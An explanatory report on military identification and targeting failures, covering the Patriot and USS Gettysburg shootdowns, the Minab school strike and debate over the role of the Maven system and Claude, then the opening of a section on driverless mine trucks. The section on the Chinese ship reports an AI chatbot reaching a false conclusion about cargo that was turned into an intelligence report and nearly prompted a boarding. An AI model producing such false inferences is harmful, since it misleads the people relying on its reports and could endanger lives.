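On the night of 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent and was at almost 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and the navigator. An RAF board of inquiry had as evidence the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board's findings.

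The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their computer classified objects by programmed rules, which covered an object's flight profile and whether it answered an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. In IFF, a ground station or aircraft sends a radio challenge, and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends back a coded reply. A missing reply doesn't prove that an object is hostile, since transponders can break.

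The computer also had rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters. Programmers had based these rules on the many such missiles available worldwide, so the rules were very broad, and a Tornado starting its descent fitted them. The air-defence crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They received no IFF reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

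The battery could challenge aircraft in Mode 4, which is encrypted, and its equipment for this worked. It could not use Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, because nobody had loaded the codes. Ground crew tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start, and it passed. But the RAF board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The board thought a power failure was the most likely reason, and some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for flying home without IFF, but the crew had no reason to use it. The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. If the transponder had lost all power, though, it presumably would not have answered in Mode 1 either, so the missing codes may have mattered less than the board's finding suggests.

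The battery also lacked data links. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The RAF board thought a crew that could see the wider airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or how to recognise false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits when the missile is real may die, so waiting is a good policy only if false alarms are much more common than missiles.

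A simple check, an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, might have prevented the accident. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete this check and that the cockpit warning cover every kind of failure.

The American inquiry gave a narrower explanation. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence. The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it treated the rules themselves as part of the cause. Britain's junior defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Repairing the RAF's Tornados would be enough only if the transponder was the whole problem. If the classification rules were also at fault, any aircraft with a failed transponder was in danger.

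The second shootdown favours the broader explanation because the Patriot system made a different mistake about a different type of aircraft. It classified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the man killed in the jet as Lieutenant Nathan White.

### 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the whole war. It rated the system a substantial success against missiles. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1.

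With 41,000 friendly sorties and only nine real missiles, even a low error rate could make most alarms false. Suppose, for simplicity, that the system has one chance per sortie to misidentify a friendly aircraft as a missile, and that it correctly identifies all nine missiles. One error per 1,000 sorties would produce 41,000 ÷ 1,000 = 41 false alarms. Adding the nine real missiles gives 50 alarms, of which 41 ÷ 50 = 82 per cent are false. A crew that fired at every alarm would therefore be firing at its own side about four times out of five, even though the software classified 99.9 per cent of friendly flights correctly.

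| Chance of mistaking a friendly sortie for a missile | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 (the war's two shootdowns) | 2 | 9 | 18% |

The last row uses the observed rate instead of an assumed one. It counts firings rather than alarms, because crews may have rejected other false alarms before firing. Patriot crews shot down 0.005 per cent of friendly sorties, yet two of their eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft. A field trial with a few hundred flights would almost certainly have missed an error this rare. The task force pointed out that the opportunities for error numbered in the millions, because many of the roughly 60 Patriot units could observe the same aircraft.

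The same arithmetic shows how much depends on reliable IFF. Before any identification, the odds that an object is a missile rather than a friendly aircraft are 9 to 41,000, or about 1 to 4,556. Suppose that missiles never reply to a challenge and that friendly aircraft fail to reply 5 per cent of the time (an invented figure). Silence is then 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. This raises the odds to about 1 to 228, so a silent object is still almost certainly friendly. If friendly aircraft failed to reply only once in 10,000 challenges, silence would multiply the odds by 10,000, and a silent object would be a missile about two times out of three.

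According to the task force, Mode 4 performed very poorly in the war. It had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the task force was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. The people who could have paid for a repair did not act on the exercise results.

The example is crude, because besides IFF a crew can use speed, height and direction to tell most aircraft from most missiles. But the real odds for the Tornado may have been even worse than in the example. All nine missiles in the task force's count were ballistic, and Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, writes in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* that nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in the area. If Iraq fired none, every alarm of that type was false, however good the software. The RAF board wanted much tighter rules based on the known Iraqi threat, and with hindsight these would have had no downside.

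The Patriot's designers had prepared for a different war, one with heavy missile attacks. The task force described the operating procedure as largely automatic, which would be necessary under such attacks. In a war with 900 missiles and 4,100 friendly sorties, the one-in-1,000 error rate would produce about four false alarms among some 900 real ones, and trusting the computer would be sensible. This is a failure of validation, because the battery may have met its specification, but the specification assumed many missiles. To find the problem before the war, testers would have had to present the system with thousands of friendly aircraft, some with faulty transponders, probably in a simulator.

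The task force asked for safe corridors for returning aircraft, better sharing of radar tracks, and more operator involvement and control. A later case suggests that giving operators a larger role is not a straightforward remedy.

### USS Gettysburg

The American cruiser USS Gettysburg has Aegis, a highly automated combat system that connects the ship's radar, computers and missiles. In December 2024, the cruiser was in charge of air and missile defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its accompanying ships in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking with drones and cruise missiles. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December, the cruiser fired on two F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier. One missile destroyed the first jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other missed the second jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy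 Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had been failing for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists several faults from the Navy's investigation. The display sometimes showed old IFF data or omitted replies in Mode 5, the encrypted mode on these ships and aircraft. The system also sometimes failed to match replies with radar tracks from the network the ships and aircraft shared. Link 16, the data link on which friendly units report their positions, also kept dropping out.

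In the week before the shootdown, according to Shukla, a watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 "casualties" a day, when there should have been none. He quotes a Navy definition of a casualty as a fault that the crew can't soon correct. Eleven of those a day seems unlikely, so the log probably included faults that sailors cleared with a reset. Mode 5 failed and was reset five times in the five hours before the shootdown. Nobody reported these failures up the chain of command, although the strike group's standing orders called for fully working IFF. Sailors who saw a fault every couple of hours may well have come to regard it as routine.

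The ships had also trained together very little. The Navy had planned ten days of joint sailing before the deployment but cut them to two because the US East Coast had too few refuelling ships. In the 45 days before the shootdown, the Gettysburg spent seven with the strike group. The joint sail was perhaps the closest thing to an operational test of the ships, aircraft and data links as one system. A strike group official told investigators that they never got the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

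The Gettysburg took no part in planning that evening's carrier strike on Houthi targets. Its crew had only a few printed slides from the briefing, which omitted the plan for the defending fighters. Link 16 failed from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m., according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, and the carrier's commanders sent some of the strike aircraft to help defend the ships. This change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors about it.

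As the last jets returned, a new watch team took over in the ship's combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs combat. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new team did not know the IFF had malfunctioned. The crew had also reduced the radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was faulty. Observers on the Gettysburg wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, a belief that would lead anyone to take an unidentified object for an enemy.

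Two fighters appeared on the screens as unknown, and the team mistook them for cruise missiles. According to Shukla's timeline, the ship detected them at 11.23 p.m. and fired at 11.24, launching the second missile about 40 seconds after the first. The leading jet was then at 2,000 feet and had checked in with the carrier for landing. The ship also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. The helicopter, whose crew had received no warning, was still close by when the ship fired the second missile.

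Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us," and the strike group's legal officer had noticed friendly symbols on a supposed missile. The watch officer who could have ordered a cease-fire did not do so for almost five minutes.

Commanders used "command by negation", which lets a subordinate act unless a superior forbids it. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, investigators concluded that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. He would have had to recognise the mistake and get an order through in about 40 seconds, which is a lot to expect. The five-minute silence looks harder to excuse, particularly with a third aircraft under threat.

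The investigators called Captain Hodges's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They said he had low situational awareness, his team could not help him regain it, and action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, and the public version of the investigation does not show whether the Navy removed him because of the shootdown.

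### Comparing the explanations

In 2003 the Patriot's software gave the crew a wrong classification, and they accepted it. On the Gettysburg the jets appeared as unknown, and people decided they were missiles. The cruiser case is therefore a weaker example of a machine making a lethal mistake, but a better one of people relying on a machine that had stopped giving them what they needed. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on information from the ship's technology.

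The cases are otherwise similar. In both, friendly aircraft were returning home, IFF failed, the data links gave a poor picture, and the people deciding whether to fire had about a minute. In each case, someone already knew that the identification equipment was unreliable.

The official explanations differ on what was to blame. The RAF board listed the Patriot's classification rules first among its contributory factors, and the Defense Science Board's task force wanted changes to software, displays and training. The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the Gettysburg shootdown to insufficient joint training and "forceful backup" (sailors speaking up when they doubt a decision) and to poor cohesion in the strike group, without mentioning equipment.

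That omission is hard to reconcile with what Navy officers told reporters on the same day. One said that the IFF fault was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet, The War Zone reports. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis. These repairs suggest that the deficiencies helped cause the shootdown. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that the Navy needed better-trained crews and would not learn that other ships had the same software fault.

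The investigators argued against blaming the equipment because they found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. This may be true of the group as a whole, since the carrier's controllers were talking to the jet that the cruiser was about to hit. The finding is less convincing for the captain, who depended on others to pass that information on. He made a bad decision, but a different captain with the same screens and the same lack of training in coordinating with the carrier might have made it too.

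The Gettysburg incident also shows the limits of the task force's call for more operator control. Three people on the ship took part in the decision, and they announced the first shot by radio before firing. Operators can correct a machine only by checking it against another source, and that night most of the other sources were broken, switched down or on another ship. Shukla thinks command by negation suits a force whose systems are all working. He argues that, given the known faults in IFF and data links, commanders should have imposed tighter procedures. Requiring the carrier's approval before firing on an unknown object near the landing path might have been enough, though it would have slowed the response to a real missile.

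### Kuwait, 2026

On the morning of 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down the jets during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones.

"Air defences" suggests a ground-based missile battery, and some commentators assumed another Patriot error. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said the general consensus was that a Patriot was responsible, and used the incident to warn about AI in weapons. It gave no evidence that software had chosen the targets, and acknowledged that the public might never learn whether software or people were at fault.

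Most reporting from sources close to the event attributes the shootdown of the US F-15s to a crewed fighter. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was believed to be responsible (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* relays a similar account from three people. A video that appears to show a Kuwaiti jet firing from close range also circulated, but The Aviationist could not confirm that it was genuine (*Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions*, 2026).

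No published evidence shows that automation played any part. If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, a pilot fired, not an automated air-defence system. IFF may still have been involved, because both types of aircraft carry it, and The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) calls the failure to identify the F-15Es the most important missing piece. Central Command said the cause was under investigation and appears to have published no finding since, so the incident shouldn't yet be counted as an AI failure.

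### Services that investigate themselves

Military investigators can obtain evidence that journalists seldom see, such as ships' logs, recorded tracks, wreckage and interviews with everyone on watch. They can also uncover near misses. Central Command's first statement about the Gettysburg mentioned only one aircraft, but investigators later established that the ship had fired at a second and targeted a third. Investigators also found the unreported IFF resets.

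Their independence is more limited. A rear admiral who commanded one carrier strike group oversaw the investigation of another. The Defense Science Board's task force included retired generals and employees of defence contractors, and its briefers included Raytheon, which makes the Patriot. Investigators can still criticise their own side. The RAF board cited its own aircraft's transponder and the misleading instructions given to its aircrew. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off the Gettysburg investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess the risk that had built up in the strike group. But these inquiries have no equivalent of a civilian accident investigator, who would decide from outside the service which questions to ask.

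The Tornado incident is a rare case with two inquiries to compare. Britain and the United States shared evidence openly and agreed on the sequence of events, but Central Command's published explanation cited only a fault in the British aircraft, while the British board also found fault with the American battery. Without the British inquiry, the public explanation might have omitted the overly broad classification rules.

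Secrecy also limits what the public can learn from these inquiries. The task force's full report on the Patriot is classified. The Gettysburg report was the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released together, and the redactions cover many of its conclusions and all disciplinary action. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that a senior official said he felt no obligation to publish the punishments "to the world". The online reading room of the U.S. Navy's safety command lists "None" under redacted safety investigation reports.

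Inquiries also tend to begin only after a loss. In February 2024 a German warship mistakenly targeted an American drone in the Red Sea, and its missiles failed to reach the drone only because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to a Business Insider article reposted by Ubirata Online. An outsider can't tell how many similar mistakes ended harmlessly and were never publicly reported. The Gettysburg investigation also doesn't state how many unknown tracks the ship handled correctly, so there is no error rate for Aegis and its crews comparable to the rough one for the Patriot.

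Publication is also slow. The British summary appeared 14 months after the Tornado crash, and the Navy released its report almost a year after the Gettysburg shootdown. By then, accounts that the first jet's pilot had shared with squadron mates were already on social media. Investigators verified the accounts, included them in the report, and explained that they had leaked because aircrew were upset that nobody seemed to be doing anything to prevent another shootdown.

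## The Minab school strike and other errors in AI-assisted targeting

Targeting support systems run mostly in command centres rather than at the edge, but weapons in the field act on their output. A Tomahawk cruise missile can steer itself to coordinates hundreds of miles away, and it will hit them just as accurately if they are those of the wrong building.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, during classes. American forces were attacking a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards next door. The published evidence points mainly to an outdated database entry that nobody had corrected. American forces were also using AI to help choose targets, and many people suspected that it had picked the school, but the evidence does not show what part the software played.

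The software is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes it as a single program in which staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. It combines satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other feeds. It can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and calculate the fuel and munitions a strike would need. Claude, a large language model from Anthropic, scans and summarises documents for it.

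*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the campaign, or about one every 86 seconds. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

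### How a school stayed on the target list

Most of what outsiders know about the strike comes from anonymous officials. The evidence for each link in the chain was as follows in early December 2026.

| Link | Standing |
|---|---|
| The building changed from part of a base to a school | Visible in satellite images |
| The target database still listed it as military | Reported from unnamed sources |
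| An analyst noted the change in 2019 | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Central Command made coordinates from the old data | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Staff vetted the target before approval | Unknown |
| An American missile hit the school | Reported from unnamed sources; official testimony goes part of the way |

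The school stood on land that once belonged to the base. The New York Times (2026) examined satellite images and found that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The nearby watchtowers had disappeared, and the building had gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The images don't show exactly when the school opened.

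The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed its data to US Central Command, the headquarters running the war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report, says the database behind such labels dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. An automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

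An analyst noticed the school in 2019 and recorded the changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool wasn't connected to the target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. US Senator Kaine (2026) asked the defense secretary why the school had stayed on the target list after the analyst's warning. His letter relies on press reports for the warning, so it isn't independent confirmation.

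The usual description of the cause, "outdated intelligence", is slightly misleading. The Decoder reports that the military's images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the fence had stood for at least three years, and Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The images were therefore probably recent enough to show the change, and the label was older than the images. Albergotti points out that reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt the label. Newer images alone might therefore not have prevented the strike.

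*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources told Cohen that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets, and that analysts could not update everything before the strikes began.

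These warnings contained less information than the analyst's note. They showed that an entry was old but not what had changed, so commanders may have known that the data was stale without knowing that someone had seen a school there. Warnings are also easier to ignore when there are too many of them. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets, 600 carry a warning and three of those 600 have become civilian buildings. A commander who ignored a warning would be right 199 times out of 200. The Patriot crews in the previous section had a similar problem with false alarms, but they had a minute to decide, while the planners had much longer.

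People briefed on the military's investigation told The New York Times that officers at Central Command then created the coordinates from the DIA's data. Ali and Stewart (2026) separately reported the outdated data for Reuters in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*. Central Command officers are responsible for checking the DIA's data, and intelligence officers should update old data with newer imagery from another agency. The New York Times notes that such checks sometimes don't happen in the opening days of a war.

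Military Times, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. Officers could still have created those coordinates by using the software. But nobody has established whether Maven produced the coordinates for the school.

Even less is known about the review before approval. Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers would normally look over a target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If anything looked odd, they could ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images taken at different times. An optional procedure called target vetting checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is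 not public whether anyone vetted this one.

Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10.45 on a Saturday morning, the start of Iran's working week. At least six precise strikes landed inside the naval compound, and a seventh appears to have hit the school directly, according to Newswav. This pattern makes a stray missile unlikely and is consistent with a weapon that hit the location its planners chose. The New York Times verified a video of a Tomahawk hitting the base, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. President Trump suggested that the missile could have been someone else's because the United States sells Tomahawks to other countries. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that only a handful of allies have them, and that neither Iran nor Israel does.

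Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The military has not officially acknowledged responsibility.

### The death toll and the unpublished findings

Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, and KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* uses the total of 182. Iranian officials had earlier told The New York Times that at least 175 people died. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) reported 165 dead, including 110 schoolgirls. The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children dead, and Kaine wrote that more than 150 civilians died, most of them children.

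Some of these numbers differ only because they count different groups. Around 120 children and 165 people in all could both be right. But the state media's figure of 168 children conflicts with the figure of 120, and none of these accounts cites a complete independent count. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes a partial check, in which its researchers reviewed lists with dozens of names and matched some to details on body bags and caskets.

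Military analysts seem to have understood the basic error quickly. Cohen's sources said that within a week the analysts had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike hit and how badly, and that these indicated American responsibility. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, which the sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. One suspected that leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted the president's claims.

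A US official gave Cohen a different explanation. The official said that an independent investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage. The general submitted a report in April, but Central Command held on to it because, according to the official, the failures went back years and needed more examination. That may be true, but Cohen's sources also said that Central Command had given only a handful of officers access to the interviews with those involved, while other commanders who might have learned from the interviews were still choosing targets in the same war.

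Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Later that month Kaine asked which officials still had to sign off on the report, and he set a deadline of 14 August for answers. Trump told an interviewer, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings, and it appears not to have done so by early December.

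International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported in September that an unreleased Pentagon review had named three contributing causes: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. The headline goes further than these findings, because relying too much on a system is a fault in how people use it and can happen even when the software works as designed. The article reports that 123 schoolchildren were killed.

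### People, old data or AI?

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the error on people. The base was a deliberate target, meaning that planners selected it in advance from intelligence and satellite images. It probably came from a list that the United States had compiled over decades, which Central Command maintains and military lawyers review. By the sources' account, AI mostly helps the military with unknown or moving targets, rather than known, fixed sites such as a naval base. The New York Times reported that investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the error, and that officials thought it unlikely.

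History supports them to some extent. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA's director told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". Most of this could describe Minab, apart from the type of building, and it happened long before anyone used a language model in targeting.

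Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake. An internet search might have found the school, and Reuters did find it in Iranian business listings. This is a reasonable argument for using AI to check targets, but a weaker defence of Maven, which included Claude and was already in use that day. The published accounts don't show whether nobody asked Maven to check this target, it checked and found nothing, or it flagged the target and somebody dismissed the warning. In his March article, Albergotti thought that human analysts had missed the school or failed to add it to the database. According to later reporting, at least one analyst apparently saw the changes, but the information then got stuck in the wrong tool.

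Other critics accept that the data was old but argue that AI made it more dangerous by speeding up its use. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military deploys these systems primarily to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Former officials in the same article said that the systems largely did what their programmers intended, and that the people using them may be unable to keep up. If one entry in 1,000 wrongly lists a civilian building as military and nobody checks, a campaign against 50 targets will probably not include such a building, but a campaign against 13,000 will include about 13.

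Checking a list of this size is feasible. If an analyst needs two hours to compare old and new images of a site and search for public information about it, checking the 1,000 targets of the first day would take 2,000 hours. The New York Times reports that the two main agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the regional commands. A hundred of them could do the work in two and a half eight-hour days, and the list was compiled over years. Maven's speed therefore didn't make it impossible to check a fixed site like Minab. It may still have encouraged commanders to plan a much longer list for the first day than they would otherwise have attempted, and to expect analysts to keep up. This seems plausible, but the only direct evidence about motive is the word "expediency" from unnamed sources, and commanders were also in a hurry at the start of wars before AI.

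The role of Maven and Claude in this strike has not been established. An expert told The National that an AI error was possible but hard to confirm, because outsiders don't know what intelligence goes into the system or how it reaches decisions. Press accounts also differ on what the software does. The Decoder reports that Maven with Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. If Maven did suggest the school, it may just have repeated the database's label. Maven's logs for the days before the strike, if they exist, could settle much of this by showing whether it proposed the site, which record it used, and who dismissed any warning.

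Albergotti writes that neither Palantir nor the military has shown any wish to remove humans entirely from strike decisions, and that Anthropic has publicly worried that the military might one day ask language models to make targeting decisions. Neither point shows what the software did at Minab. Angelo (2026), in *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, notes that the military reportedly used Claude in the attack on Iran although Trump had told agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic.

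Cooper said in a video message that AI tools help his staff sift through vast amounts of data in seconds, and that humans always make the final decision on what to strike, according to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*. This policy statement doesn't answer the question lawmakers asked about Minab, quoted by Military Times: "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?", since a person can approve a target without checking it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the Pentagon's Maven project, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

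On the published evidence, the strike was mainly a failure of data and procedure. The claim that AI contributed by speeding up the campaign is reasonable but unproven, and there is very little evidence so far that a model's own error led to the school being targeted.

### What a test of the software would have missed

A test of Maven alone could easily have given it a perfect score. Suppose testers load the target database, ask the system for military sites near Minab, and compare its answers with the same database. The system returns the school, the database lists the school as military, and the testers record a correct answer. To find the error in the database, they would have needed labels from another source, such as recent images that someone had examined without seeing the existing entry.

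The warnings would probably have passed a laboratory test as well. A tester would check that an alert appears when an entry is older than some limit, and according to CNN the alerts did appear. The test wouldn't show whether a commander in a hurry would act on one. It also wouldn't have covered the missing connection between the analyst's tool and the target database, because each system could have met its own specification without it.

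An operational test of the whole process, with real staff working at wartime speed, could have covered all of this. It could include two exercises that don't require access to the inside of a model. Testers could take a practice target list, add 50 sites known to have changed from military to civilian use, and count how many are still on it at final approval. They could also enter a correction in an analyst's tool and time how long it takes to reach the officers who produce coordinates. At Minab, that seems to have taken more than six years.

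After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. According to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more public information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. These changes suggest that Maven could have run such checks earlier, but they don't prove that it caused the error, since the checks would be useful wherever the error started.

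But Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the site from one day's list, the old label stays in the database until somebody changes it, and another planner may use it later. Commanders can also bypass the new flags, as they reportedly bypassed the old warnings.

### The Chinese ship

In a case that CNN made public in September 2026, the error seems to have come from the AI itself. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) cites four people familiar with the episode. The planned operation was to intercept and board the ship, not to fire a missile at it.

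*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst with Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and reached a false conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. They called off the operation after finding that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

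People therefore noticed the error by going back to the source material. Neither Schuler nor The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which carries the AFP news agency's account, explains what prompted them to look. If they were following a routine step before any boarding, the checks worked, though later than they should have, but if one officer happened to have doubts, the military was lucky. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Special Operations Command Pacific, Central Command and the Pentagon did not immediately reply to requests for comment, so the whole account rests on four anonymous sources.

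The second use of AI probably did as much harm as the first. The claim appeared in the usual format of an intelligence report, so readers could not tell that a model had supplied the central inference. A note that attributed the inference to a chatbot would have invited questions. Requiring reports to identify such inferences and link to the documents behind them would be inexpensive and would have shown reviewers where to look first.

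The ship was also a single target with obvious diplomatic risks, so senior people had reason to examine it closely. An interception takes hours, and a commander can recall a boarding party. The school, by contrast, was one of a thousand entries on the first morning of a war, and nothing in its entry suggested it deserved more attention than the rest.

The episode is a reason for caution about relying on AI to catch outdated data, because a model that searches public sources for signs of a school can also invent a weapons shipment. If software wrongly flags a real base as a school, an analyst loses some time checking it, but a false claim that creates a new target can get people killed. This favours using AI more freely to question targets than to propose them. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 covers both kinds of work, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. CNN found that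 military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no common standard for verifying AI output.

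## Safety regulators' reports on driverless mine trucks and factory robots

Mine-safety regulators deal with much smaller events than the Minab strike, but they publish more of what they learn than the military does. In Western Australia, mining companies report dangerous events to the state regulator even when nobody gets hurt, and the regulator publishes short bulletins listing the causes of some of these events.

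Most of the machines involved are haul trucks, which carry rock from an excavator to a dump. Mining companies first put driverless trucks into commercial service in 2008, in Chile and Australia. The trucks follow GPS routes that staff lay out in advance, and a "permission line" marks the stretch of road each truck is about to use. Crewed vehicles in the same area carry a unit that broadcasts their position and a screen that shows where the trucks are heading. The control system keeps a "safety bubble" around each crewed vehicle. The system depends on a wireless network, although the trucks also have their own sensors, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

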